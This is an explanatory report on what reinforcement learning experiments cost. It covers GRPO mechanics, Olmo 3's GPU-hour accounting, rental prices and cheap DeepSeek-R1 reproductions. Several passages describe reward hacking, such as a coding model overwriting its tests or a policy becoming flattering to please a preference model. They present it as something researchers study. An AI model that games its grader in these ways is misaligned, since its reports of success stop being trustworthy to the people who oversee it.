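# What reinforcement learning experiments cost in AI safety research

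## How reinforcement learning on a language model works and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use the method to turn a model that only continues text into one that holds a conversation or works through a mathematics problem. AI safety researchers, who study how models come to behave in ways their makers did not intend, often have to use it too, and it costs them far more than training on a fixed set of examples.

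Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training a chat or reasoning model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a smaller collection of good answers. Both stages use text that exists before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers to prompts and learns from their scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. Verifiable rewards come from a rule or program, for example by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running tests.

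Pretraining usually costs more than reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, or 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour.) Safety researchers can avoid the cost of pretraining by downloading a model that someone else has pretrained, but the cost of reinforcement learning is harder to avoid.

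### Why safety researchers run the training themselves

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A coding model whose score depends on passing tests may learn to overwrite the tests. RLHF has similar side effects. If the preference model gives higher scores to flattering or long-winded answers, the chat model gradually becomes more flattering and long-winded. Such behaviour can arise even if the training data contains no examples of it. The policy (the model being trained) produces it by chance in some attempts, the grader rewards it, and the next updates make it more common.

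A finished model shows only the end of that process. A researcher who wants to know when the cheating began, or whether a better grader would have prevented it, needs to train a policy on a task with a known loophole, save copies along the way, and repeat the training with one thing changed. Fine-tuning a model on written examples of cheating is much cheaper, but then the researcher has chosen what the model learns, and the result may differ from what a policy learns by trial and error.

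### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy produces several rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt from prompt to final answer, including any tool use, and the number of rollouts per prompt is the group size. Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts and a group size of 16 in their mathematics experiments, for a total of 768 rollouts per step. Each rollout could run to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution, so the policy could generate up to about 11 million tokens per step.

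Generating that text is slow because the policy writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the previous ones. Output lengths also vary widely. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recorded the workloads of reinforcement learning runs during the development of real models. On mathematics tasks, the median output was 8,388 tokens, but a tenth of outputs exceeded 18,500. If the software waits for every rollout before it updates the model, the processors that finish short answers sit idle until the long ones are done. The paper reports that a step usually takes minutes, and sometimes more than an hour, compared with several seconds for other kinds of language-model training.

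The software then scores each rollout. It can check a mathematical answer with a rule, at almost no cost. If no rule can score the rollout, the software runs a trained reward model on it or sends it to a judge, which is a stronger language model with instructions for grading.

The raw scores do not yet tell the software what to reinforce. A score of 1 means little on a prompt that the policy always gets right, and a good deal on one that it nearly always fails. Most of the experiments in recent open research deal with this through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and computes an advantage:

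advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean score is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

(Some software divides by the group size minus one when it computes the standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±0.87 here. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.)

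At the end of the step, the software changes the model's weights so that the tokens of rollouts 1 and 4 become more probable and those of rollouts 2 and 3 less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the update treats good and bad reasoning within an answer alike. It also treats honest and dishonest successes alike, so if rollout 4 earned its point through a loophole, its tokens get the same push as those of rollout 1.

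Now suppose that all four rollouts score 1, or that all four score 0. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards therefore provide no signal for updating the policy, although the processors still had to generate all the text.

This matters for experiments with rare behaviour. If a policy cannot solve a task honestly but tries a cheat that works in 1% of rollouts, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no cheat (0.99 to the sixteenth power) and provide no learning signal. Raising the group size to 64 reduces that share to 53%, but requires generating four times as many rollouts per group. When a group of 16 does contain a single cheat, the cheat's advantage is about +3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. So a policy may go a long time without finding a loophole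 and then learn it fast, and an experimenter on a small budget may stop too early to see it.

GRPO reinforces rare successes strongly because it divides by the standard deviation, and researchers disagree about whether to keep that division. A variant named Dr. GRPO drops it. Khatri and colleagues compared both versions with a third, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and found that all three performed similarly on mathematics. They did not test how quickly a policy learns to cheat.

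### The value model and the KL penalty

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains the policy alongside a second network, called the value model or critic, which estimates the score the policy can expect from any point in a partly written answer. A token's advantage depends on how the outcome compares with that estimate. The critic is commonly another copy of the language model, so it takes up memory and needs its own updates. It is also hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a reward, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes as the typical case for language models.

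GRPO replaces the critic with the mean reward of a group of rollouts for the same prompt. This saves compute, but generating more rollouts uses up part of the saving. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, since it judges each rollout only by comparison with the others in its group.

Both algorithms limit how much one batch can change the policy. For each token, they divide its probability under the current weights by its probability when the policy generated it. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely. This keeps a few lucky rollouts from changing the model a lot in one step, but it doesn't prevent slow drift over hundreds of steps.

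The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, typically the base or fine-tuned model from which training began. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Each answer contributes the natural logarithm, measured in nats, of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. An answer that has become twice as likely contributes 0.69 nats. The KL divergence is the average over the policy's own answers. The training software multiplies it by a weight, β, and penalizes the policy by that amount.

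How much the KL penalty restrains a policy depends heavily on its coefficient, β. Suppose that cheating scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the starting model cheats once in a thousand attempts. A policy that maximizes its average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies the starting odds of cheating by e^(1/β). Cheating then rises to about 0.27% of attempts if β is 1, and to about 96% if β is 0.1. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but the example shows why two experiments on the same loophole can get different results when their penalties differ.

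Many recent runs have no KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues left it out of their starting algorithm, which they write is consistent with reports of large-scale training. Leaving it out also avoids running the reference model on every rollout. A safety experiment that keeps a strong penalty may therefore understate how much a policy would change under the settings that large developers use.

### On-policy and offline training

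PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, which train on rollouts that the current policy, or a version a few updates old, has just produced. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses or preferences collected beforehand. Supervised fine-tuning is offline in this sense, and so is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Advantages go out of date as the policy changes, because they describe how an answer compares with what the policy usually does. This is the problem with generating rollouts once and reusing them throughout training, even though that would be far cheaper. Suppose the policy once solved a problem half the time and now always solves it. Training on a stored group with scores 1, 0, 0, 1 would keep pushing the policy away from mistakes it no longer makes.

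*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how GRPO partly corrects for using rollouts from an older policy. It weights each rollout's advantage by the ratio of new to old token probabilities, which approximates an update from fresh rollouts. This works while the two policies are close, but small differences compound over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new policy, the whole answer is about 21,000 times more likely. Token-by-token clipping avoids weights this large, but the correction is then no longer exact.

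Stored datasets also limit safety research because they contain only what some earlier model did. If a policy would discover a new exploit at step 300, after learning several other things, rollouts from step 0 are unlikely to contain it.

Training can tolerate slightly stale rollouts, and allowing them saves money. In an asynchronous system, some processors keep generating rollouts with slightly old weights while others train, so fewer sit idle. Khatri and colleagues let the trainer run up to a set number of updates ahead of the generators and found that a limit of eight worked best in their set-up. This still counts as on-policy training in this report, because the rollouts are never more than a few updates out of date.

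### What goes into the bill

The cost of a research project follows from an identity:

project cost = (GPU-hours per run × price per GPU-hour × number of runs) + environment costs + judge-model fees

The GPU-hours for a run are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they are reserved, including idle time. They cover both generating text and updating the model's weights, and generation often takes the larger share. Running a reward model on the same machines adds to the GPU-hours, while using another company's model as a judge is counted separately as a fee.

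It is easy to underestimate how many runs an experiment needs. Two runs with identical settings can end differently because of chance in the sampling, so a careful experimenter repeats each setting under comparison with several seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Runs that crash or have a broken grader cost as much per hour as the runs reported in the paper. The study by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, four times as many as its longest single run.

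Environment costs cover tasks, tools, graders and the sandboxes (isolated containers or virtual machines) where a policy's code runs. They are close to zero for a public set of mathematics problems but can be large for realistic software work.

In an invented example, one training run uses eight H100s for ten hours, which is 80 GPU-hours, or $319 at $3.99 per GPU-hour. Testing four settings with three seeds each takes 12 runs, and four failed runs bring the total to 16 runs and $5,107. If each run has 100 steps of 256 rollouts, and using a judge costs $0.002 per rollout, the judge adds $819. The total is nearly $6,000, about 19 times the hardware cost of one run.

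### The price of an H100-hour

This report converts GPU time to dollars at $3.99 per hour for one Nvidia H100, the chip used in much of this research. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a survey of providers' price lists by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists this as the cloud company Lambda's on-demand price per GPU for an eight-GPU machine, with prices checked on October 10, 2026. A small research group can rent such a machine without a long contract, and eight GPUs are enough for many of the smaller experiments.

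Other buyers pay different amounts. The same survey lists Amazon's on-demand price as $6.88 and the price of Microsoft's eight-GPU machine as $12.29 per GPU. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals was $2.74 on October 16, while the median advertised price for that week was $3.53. An estimate based on $3.99 could therefore be about 46% too high for a group that bargains well and much too low for one that is tied to a large cloud provider.

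Prices also change quickly enough to distort comparisons between years. Lambda charged $2.99 for the same machine in 2025, so an identical run would have cost a quarter less. When researchers report what they paid in dollars, that figure is better evidence of their costs than a conversion at the fixed rate, which is for comparing runs known only by their GPU-hours.

A rate of $3.99 an hour gives a low estimate of the rental bill for runs on H200 or B200 chips. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports figures from the compute-trading platform Ornn. On September 7, 2026, the H200, which has more memory than the H100, rented for $4.56 an hour, 39% more than the H100's $3.28. The newer B200 cost $6.75 in Ornn's figures, roughly twice as much as the H100. The undated price list in Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* implies a smaller premium for the H200 over the H100, about 20%.

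## Olmo 3: where the compute goes in a documented run

Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released in late 2025. Ai2 also published the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can trace the compute used for reinforcement learning in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training worked. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the GPU-hours and energy for the whole project, including failed runs.

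The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first. Ai2 trained the Think models by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a form of GRPO with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. The reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Ai2 used rules or test programs to score answers to the mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts. For general chat, it hosted another open model, Qwen3 32B, as the judge, so it used GPU time for judging instead of paying fees.

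### Why generation and training strain different parts of the chip

For each token it generates, a GPU reads every weight of the model from memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 4.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.014 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

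Generating many rollouts at once helps because the GPU can then read the weights once to produce a token for each of them. By the same figures, keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 300 simultaneous rollouts, but in practice memory tends to run out sooner. The GPU has to store and read a cache of intermediate results for the earlier tokens of every rollout. Zhou and colleagues found that on a coding task with long outputs, 16 GPUs often ran short of room for the cache, and the software had to discard parts of it and recompute them.

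Weight updates, by contrast, are limited by the speed of arithmetic. The rollouts are already complete, so the GPU can process thousands of their tokens in parallel each time it reads the weights.

In Ai2's two-hour benchmark on Nvidia's older A100 chips, the generators used 43% of the available memory bandwidth and 1% of the available arithmetic capacity, even after Ai2's engineers had more than tripled their speed. In pretraining, by contrast, the 7B model used about 43% of the arithmetic capacity of its H100s. A chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would therefore speed up generation very little. *DORA* (2026), a paper on a training system, similarly notes that extra compute cannot shorten the longest rollouts.

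### How Ai2 divided its GPUs

Ai2 ran rollout generation and training on separate machines. For the 32B Think model, 20 nodes of eight H100s generated rollouts and eight nodes trained on them, for a total of 224 GPUs. Even with 2.5 times as many GPUs generating as training, the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about 5 times as much compute as training for the 32B model and about 14 times as much for the 7B model. The 7B run had seven nodes for generation and two for training. If its trainer was busy a quarter of the time, like the 32B trainer, the ratio is 14, because 7 ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 14. The same calculation for the 32B model, with 20 nodes for generation and eight for training, gives 20 ÷ (8 × 0.25) = 10, so the published figure of 5 looks too low unless they counted compute differently. The paper also describes a typical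 run in which training took only 125 seconds of each 1,000-second step, which would make the ratio even higher.

Ai2 could not easily cut the number of idle trainers. Training needs memory for gradients and optimizer state as well as for the weights, and the team had already chosen the smallest configuration that fit in memory. The team suspects that a better arrangement exists for the 32B model.

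Generation takes a smaller share of the time when answers are short. Zhou and colleagues found that generation took over 80% of the time on a coding task but only 30–40% on some video tasks. The coding outputs averaged 9,329 tokens, while the video answers averaged 167 tokens after an input of 3,123. A long input takes comparatively little time because the GPU can process its tokens in parallel. Writing tokens one by one took 85.4% of the time on coding and 11.7% on video.

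Several papers on training systems report shares between these extremes. Generation took 50–76% of step time in *TAILROLL* (2026) and 60–80% of training time in *BatchGen* (2026), and *BubbleSpec* (2026) states that its share often exceeds 70%. All three papers propose ways to speed up generation, so their authors had reason to pick workloads where it is slow. Ai2's experience with long reasoning was similar, though.

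Renting more GPUs may not save time. When Zhou and colleagues went from 64 to 128 GPUs on a search task, generation slowed from 492 to 586 seconds per step because the GPUs spent more time exchanging data. At a fixed hourly price per GPU, the same rollouts would cost 2.4 times as much.

### Uneven rollout lengths

Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. Under static batching, each generator takes a fixed set of prompts and accepts no new ones until the last rollout finishes, so a slot with a shorter rollout sits empty until then. If the longest rollout reaches the limit, the wasted share of compute is (32,000 − 14,628) ÷ 32,000, or 54%. Ettinger and colleagues give this as an upper bound, since not every batch contains a rollout that long.

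A few rollouts can delay work on many GPUs. In *BatchGen*'s example, 16 GPUs shared 256 rollouts. For 30–80% of the generation time, eight or fewer rollouts were still running, which is at most one for every two GPUs.

Cutting off long answers would save money but change what the policy learns. On an image task, Zhou and colleagues found that correct answers were generally longer than incorrect ones, so a tight length limit could cut off many of the correct ones.

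Another idea, suggested by Zhou and colleagues, is to sample each prompt first and use the resulting length to schedule the rest of its group, since answers to the same prompt tend to be similarly long. This may not save much time. In *TAILROLL*'s tests, a scheduler that knew every length in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time. Length is also a poor guide on tasks with tools, because waiting for a tool or sandbox can take longer than writing the text (*ReFlow*, 2026).

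### Continuous batching and asynchronous training

Ai2 used continuous batching, in which a new prompt takes over a slot as soon as the previous rollout ends. This raised generation speed by only 11% in the benchmark, from 881 to 975 tokens per second. The generators still had to finish every rollout in progress before loading new weights, and they waited for one another. Letting each generator start and stop independently, together with other software fixes, raised the speed to 1,358 tokens per second.

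The largest gain came from in-flight updates, a technique from the PipelineRL system, which raised the speed to 2,949 tokens per second. This technique loads new weights while rollouts are still in progress, so a rollout may begin under one version of the policy and end under another.

An early 7B run took 14 days on nine nodes to go through the data once. With continuous batching and in-flight updates, Ai2 could do the same in seven days on five nodes. This reduced the compute from 24,192 to 6,720 GPU-hours, or from about $97,000 to $27,000 at this report's price of $3.99 per H100-hour.

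In-flight updates are a form of asynchronous training. Synchronous training alternates between generation and weight updates. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, reports that this leaves most GPUs idle for a large part of each batch when tasks involve long contexts or tools. *ReFlow* measured idle time of up to 60% of a step when training a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, a setup that a small safety group might rent.

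Zhou and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they trained for 80 steps on two nodes of H800s:

| Maximum age of rollouts, in updates | Time | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 52 h 14 min | 84.4% | 32.6% | 74.3% |
| 8 | 33 h 50 min | 84.7% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| 16 | 35 h 15 min | 82.6% | 32.7% | 74.1% |

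Allowing rollouts up to eight updates old cut the time by 35%, with little change in scores on the three mathematics tests. The saving may be smaller in other setups, because generation and training had one node each here, and in the synchronous run one node was idle whenever the other worked. Similar test scores also do not establish that a policy trained on older rollouts would find the same loopholes at the same point in training.

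Asynchronous training can introduce its own bias because short rollouts finish first. The first batches may contain too many of them, and the policy may learn a false link between length and reward. To prevent this, the system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) generated several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that long rollouts are also more likely to be out of date by the time they end. The Solar Open 2 system excludes tokens that are too old from the update and trains on the rest of the rollout. A researcher studying whether reinforcement learning makes answers longer would need to check that such effects are not producing the result.

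Large developers use asynchronous training anyway. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek now uses it for nearly all its reinforcement learning tasks. DeepSeek runs generation and training on the same GPUs, and training interrupts generation once enough rollouts are ready. This avoids a separate set of trainers that wait for data, as Ai2's did.

### Replacing groups that carry no signal

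Dropping the groups whose rollouts all get the same score shrinks the batch, and the problem can get worse as the policy learns to solve more prompts in every rollout. An earlier method, dynamic sampling, handled this by sampling three times as many prompts as each batch needed. Ai2's version, active sampling, keeps collecting finished groups and sending out new prompts until the batch is full. For the 7B model, Ai2 also generated eight rollouts per prompt before training and removed the prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

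Replacing these groups keeps the batch full, but the discarded rollouts still cost money. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Indian company Gnani.AI in which 35–49% of the groups with verifiable rewards carried no signal. At those rates, a run has to generate between 1.5 and 2 groups for each one it uses.

The discards also changed what the experiment tested. The team had planned a mixture of 70% judge-scored prompts and 30% prompts with verifiable rewards. None of the discarded groups were judge-scored, so the weight updates used a mixture of roughly 80% to 20%.

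### The bill for Olmo 3.1

The first 32B Think model had about five days of reinforcement learning, and Ai2 lost at least one of them to technical problems. After releasing it, Ai2 continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think:

224 GPUs × 21 days × 24 hours = 112,896 GPU-hours

The extension cost $450,455 at $3.99 per GPU-hour, and would cost about $226,000 at the $2 rate that Ettinger and colleagues use in their estimate for the project. If the trainers were idle for three-quarters of the time, as in the paper's general description, more than a fifth of the cost was for idle GPUs.

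Morrison and colleagues give a lower total of 95,900 GPU-hours for the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning, which is equivalent to 17.8 days on 224 GPUs. Time lost to crashes may explain some of the difference. Their figures for all four final models are as follows, with the dollar conversion added:

| Model | Trainer GPU-hours | Generator GPU-hours | Cost at $3.99 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
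| 32B Think | 27,400 | 68,500 | $382,641 |
| 32B Instruct | 2,853 | 2,853 | $22,767 |
| 7B Think | 4,880 | 4,880 | $38,942 |
| 7B Instruct | 472 | 3,305 | $15,070 |

The hours for 32B Think exactly match its split of 20 nodes to eight, but the hours for 7B Think do not match its split of seven to two, which should have given the generators 3.5 times as many hours as the trainer. The estimate that the 7B model used 14 times as much compute for generation as for training is therefore less reliable.

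Long reasoning accounts for most of the difference in compute between the Think and Instruct models. The 32B Think trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for 32B Instruct, and its reinforcement learning took about 17 times as many GPU-hours. Safety researchers whose questions don't depend on long reasoning can save a great deal of compute by using a model that answers directly.

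The imbalance between generation and training is larger in energy than in GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues put the power draw at about 600 watts per generator GPU and 130–220 watts per trainer GPU, as the trainers were idle much of the time. For 32B Think, the generators account for 85,817 kilowatt-hours of data-centre electricity and the trainers for 12,148, a ratio of 7 to 1. The generators' figure is partly an estimate, calculated by multiplying their GPU-hours by 600 watts and by the paper's allowance for servers and cooling. GPU-hours are the better guide to a research budget because researchers pay rent on idle GPUs too.

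### From the released run to the whole project

Morrison and colleagues count 1,412,630 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning across Ai2's Olmo 3 project. The final runs for the four models took about 115,000 of those hours, or about one-twelfth. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, the final runs cost about $459,000 and all the reinforcement learning cost $5.6 million. In pretraining, the final runs took about a third of the total, because they were so large compared with the experiments before them. In reinforcement learning, Ai2 repeatedly tested rewards, ways of generating rollouts and training settings.

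The total would have been higher if Ai2 had tested everything it wanted to, but Ettinger and colleagues write that reinforcement learning experiments were too long and expensive for that. The team instead tried individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps, tested changes to the algorithm on mathematics alone, and reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model. A safety group that compares a few conditions on an existing recipe may need much less exploration than a developer looking for the best model, so the ratio of 12 does not necessarily apply to its work.

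Company accounts show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, it estimates 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These figures cover pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and they depend on assumptions about rental prices and how efficiently the companies used their chips. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave GPUs idle more often.

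A published compute figure can cover only a small part of a project. Raj and colleagues report 763 H200 GPU-hours for the 40-step reinforcement learning run behind Gnani.AI's released model, but this total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, comparison experiments and all the unreleased branches. The model has about 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, so it costs less to run than a conventional model of that size. The training run would cost $3,044 at this report's H100 price, or $3,479 at the September 2026 H200 price of $4.56 per GPU-hour.

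For safety research, some of the work excluded from the compute total matters more than the released run. That run improved the model's mathematics and science, but on a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. No reward depended on the language of the answer. The team then trained a separate branch from the same starting model, with a reward for using the right language and several other changes. The starting model scored 36.5 on the reading test, the released model 17.2, and the new branch 50.4. This suggests that the choice of rewards caused the problem, but the team changed too many things at once to attribute the improvement to the language reward alone. Separating the causes would take further runs, and the 763 GPU-hours do not include even the new branch.

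## The cheap reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek published two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first imitating written solutions. By April, several other groups had reported similar behaviour in much smaller models, at costs between $9 and $4,500.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs (written as "64*8" in the paper, which is easy to misread as 648). The total of about 101,000 GPU-hours is slightly less than Ai2 used for its 21-day extension of Olmo 3. R1 took about 80 hours on the same GPUs.

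| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at DeepSeek's assumed $2 | Cost at $3.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | $402,990 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | $19,950 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | $163,590 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | $586,530 |

The total excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials with a 30B model and the pretraining of the base model, DeepSeek-V3. According to SemiAnalysis' *deepseek debates*, the figure of about $6 million often quoted for DeepSeek-V3 covers only GPU time for the pretraining run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it.

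In each training step, R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek used rules to check the final answer and the format. On AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek called a sudden increase in "wait" an "aha moment" and presented it as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work.

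The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, which may explain part of the change.

### The reproductions

*TinyZero*, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues, appeared in the same month as DeepSeek's paper. Its main task was Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, and a program can check the result. The team trained base models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. The smallest, with 0.5B parameters, failed to learn to reason, while the 3B model learned to check its answers and search for alternatives. The cost was under $30, according to the project's README, which is enough for about 7.5 hours on an H100 GPU at $3.99 an hour.

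Other groups worked on mathematics problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the Dr. GRPO variant in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100s. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model, on about 40,000 competition problems. They saved compute by starting with a short length limit and raising it to 16,000 tokens at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520.

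Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) cut costs further in *Tina* by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They ran generation and training on the same two L40S GPUs, which rented for about $1 an hour each.

Two projects used larger models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training 7B and 32B models using PPO with no KL penalty. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied one GRPO recipe to ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with about 8,000 problems for each.

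| Project | Starting model | Task | Hardware and compute | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TinyZero* | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 3B | Countdown | 1–2 GPUs | under $30 | Self-checking at 3B, failure at 0.5B |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 8 A100s, 216 GPU-hours | about $256 | AIME 2024: 16.7% to 43.3% |
| DeepScaleR (Luo and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | AIME 2024: 28.8% to 43.1% |
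| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Reasoning | A tenth of the steps in DeepSeek's run on the same 32B model | — | Beat that run on three tests |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (Zeng and colleagues) | Ten models, 0.5B–32B | Mathematics | 8,192 rollouts per step | — | Higher average scores in all ten |
| Tina (Wang and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | 2 L40S, about 8 GPU-hours | $9 | AIME 2024: 23.3% to 43.3% |

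The $256 was converted from A100-hours at $1.18 each, the rate implied by DeepScaleR's figures. Tina's $9 covers training and testing the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). The full run, with tests of all its checkpoints, cost $31, including $17 for testing. All the experiments in the paper together cost $526.

The table leaves out models made only by fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. One example is s1, a 32B Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. DeepSeek also made six smaller models this way, using 800,000 examples. This training generates no rollouts, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of reinforcement learning. It also can't be used to test whether reinforcement learning produces self-reflection, because a model can copy self-reflection from the examples.

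DeepScaleR and Tina are borderline reproductions because both started from the smallest of DeepSeek's six fine-tuned models, which had already learned from R1's outputs to reason at length. Their budgets paid for improving that model, whereas R1-Zero started from a base model.

Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek's procedure directly would take at least 70,000 A100-hours, even with a 1.5B model. R1-Zero, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, took only about 1.4 times as many GPU-hours to train, though on newer chips. The estimate therefore probably reflects older hardware and less efficient software as well as the demands of the method.

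### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and checked the answers for self-reflection, using a list of phrases and a second language model as judge. They found self-reflection in nearly all the models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was trained. One of DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers contains the words "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

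R1-Zero's answers included self-reflection more often than its base model's, but self-reflection did not reliably make them more accurate. The team sampled 100 answers per question and compared those with and without self-reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate.

Longer answers are weak evidence too. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token contributes −0.001 in the short answer and only −0.00025 in the long one. The policy can therefore drift towards long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, answers grew less and wrong answers became far shorter.

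Some of the improvement in accuracy also came from overcoming a poor prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5% on five mathematics tests with Qwen's standard prompt template, the fixed text placed around each question, and 38.2% with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had pretrained the model on questions joined to their answers. After reinforcement learning it reached 51.4%, which was 24.9 points above its original score with Qwen's template but only 13.2 above its original score without one. With the template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the model scored 0.0% before reinforcement learning, so almost any successful training would have appeared to produce a large gain.

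Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence that reinforcement learning can still change how a model reasons. They used GPT-4o to identify verification and backtracking in the models' answers. In Mistral-Small-24B, these behaviours rose from almost 0% to about 50%. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B also came to check their answers and work through cases much more often. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already did so before training and changed little.

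Zeng and colleagues found that words such as "recheck" and "wait" stayed rare in DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers, even as GPT-4o detected more and more self-checking. Many answers recalculated a result without using any of the listed words. DeepSeek's word counts could therefore miss real changes in reasoning, or pick up changes in wording alone.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because training can make a rare behaviour common. But they undermine the stronger claim in *TinyZero*'s README that a model develops self-checking "all on its own".

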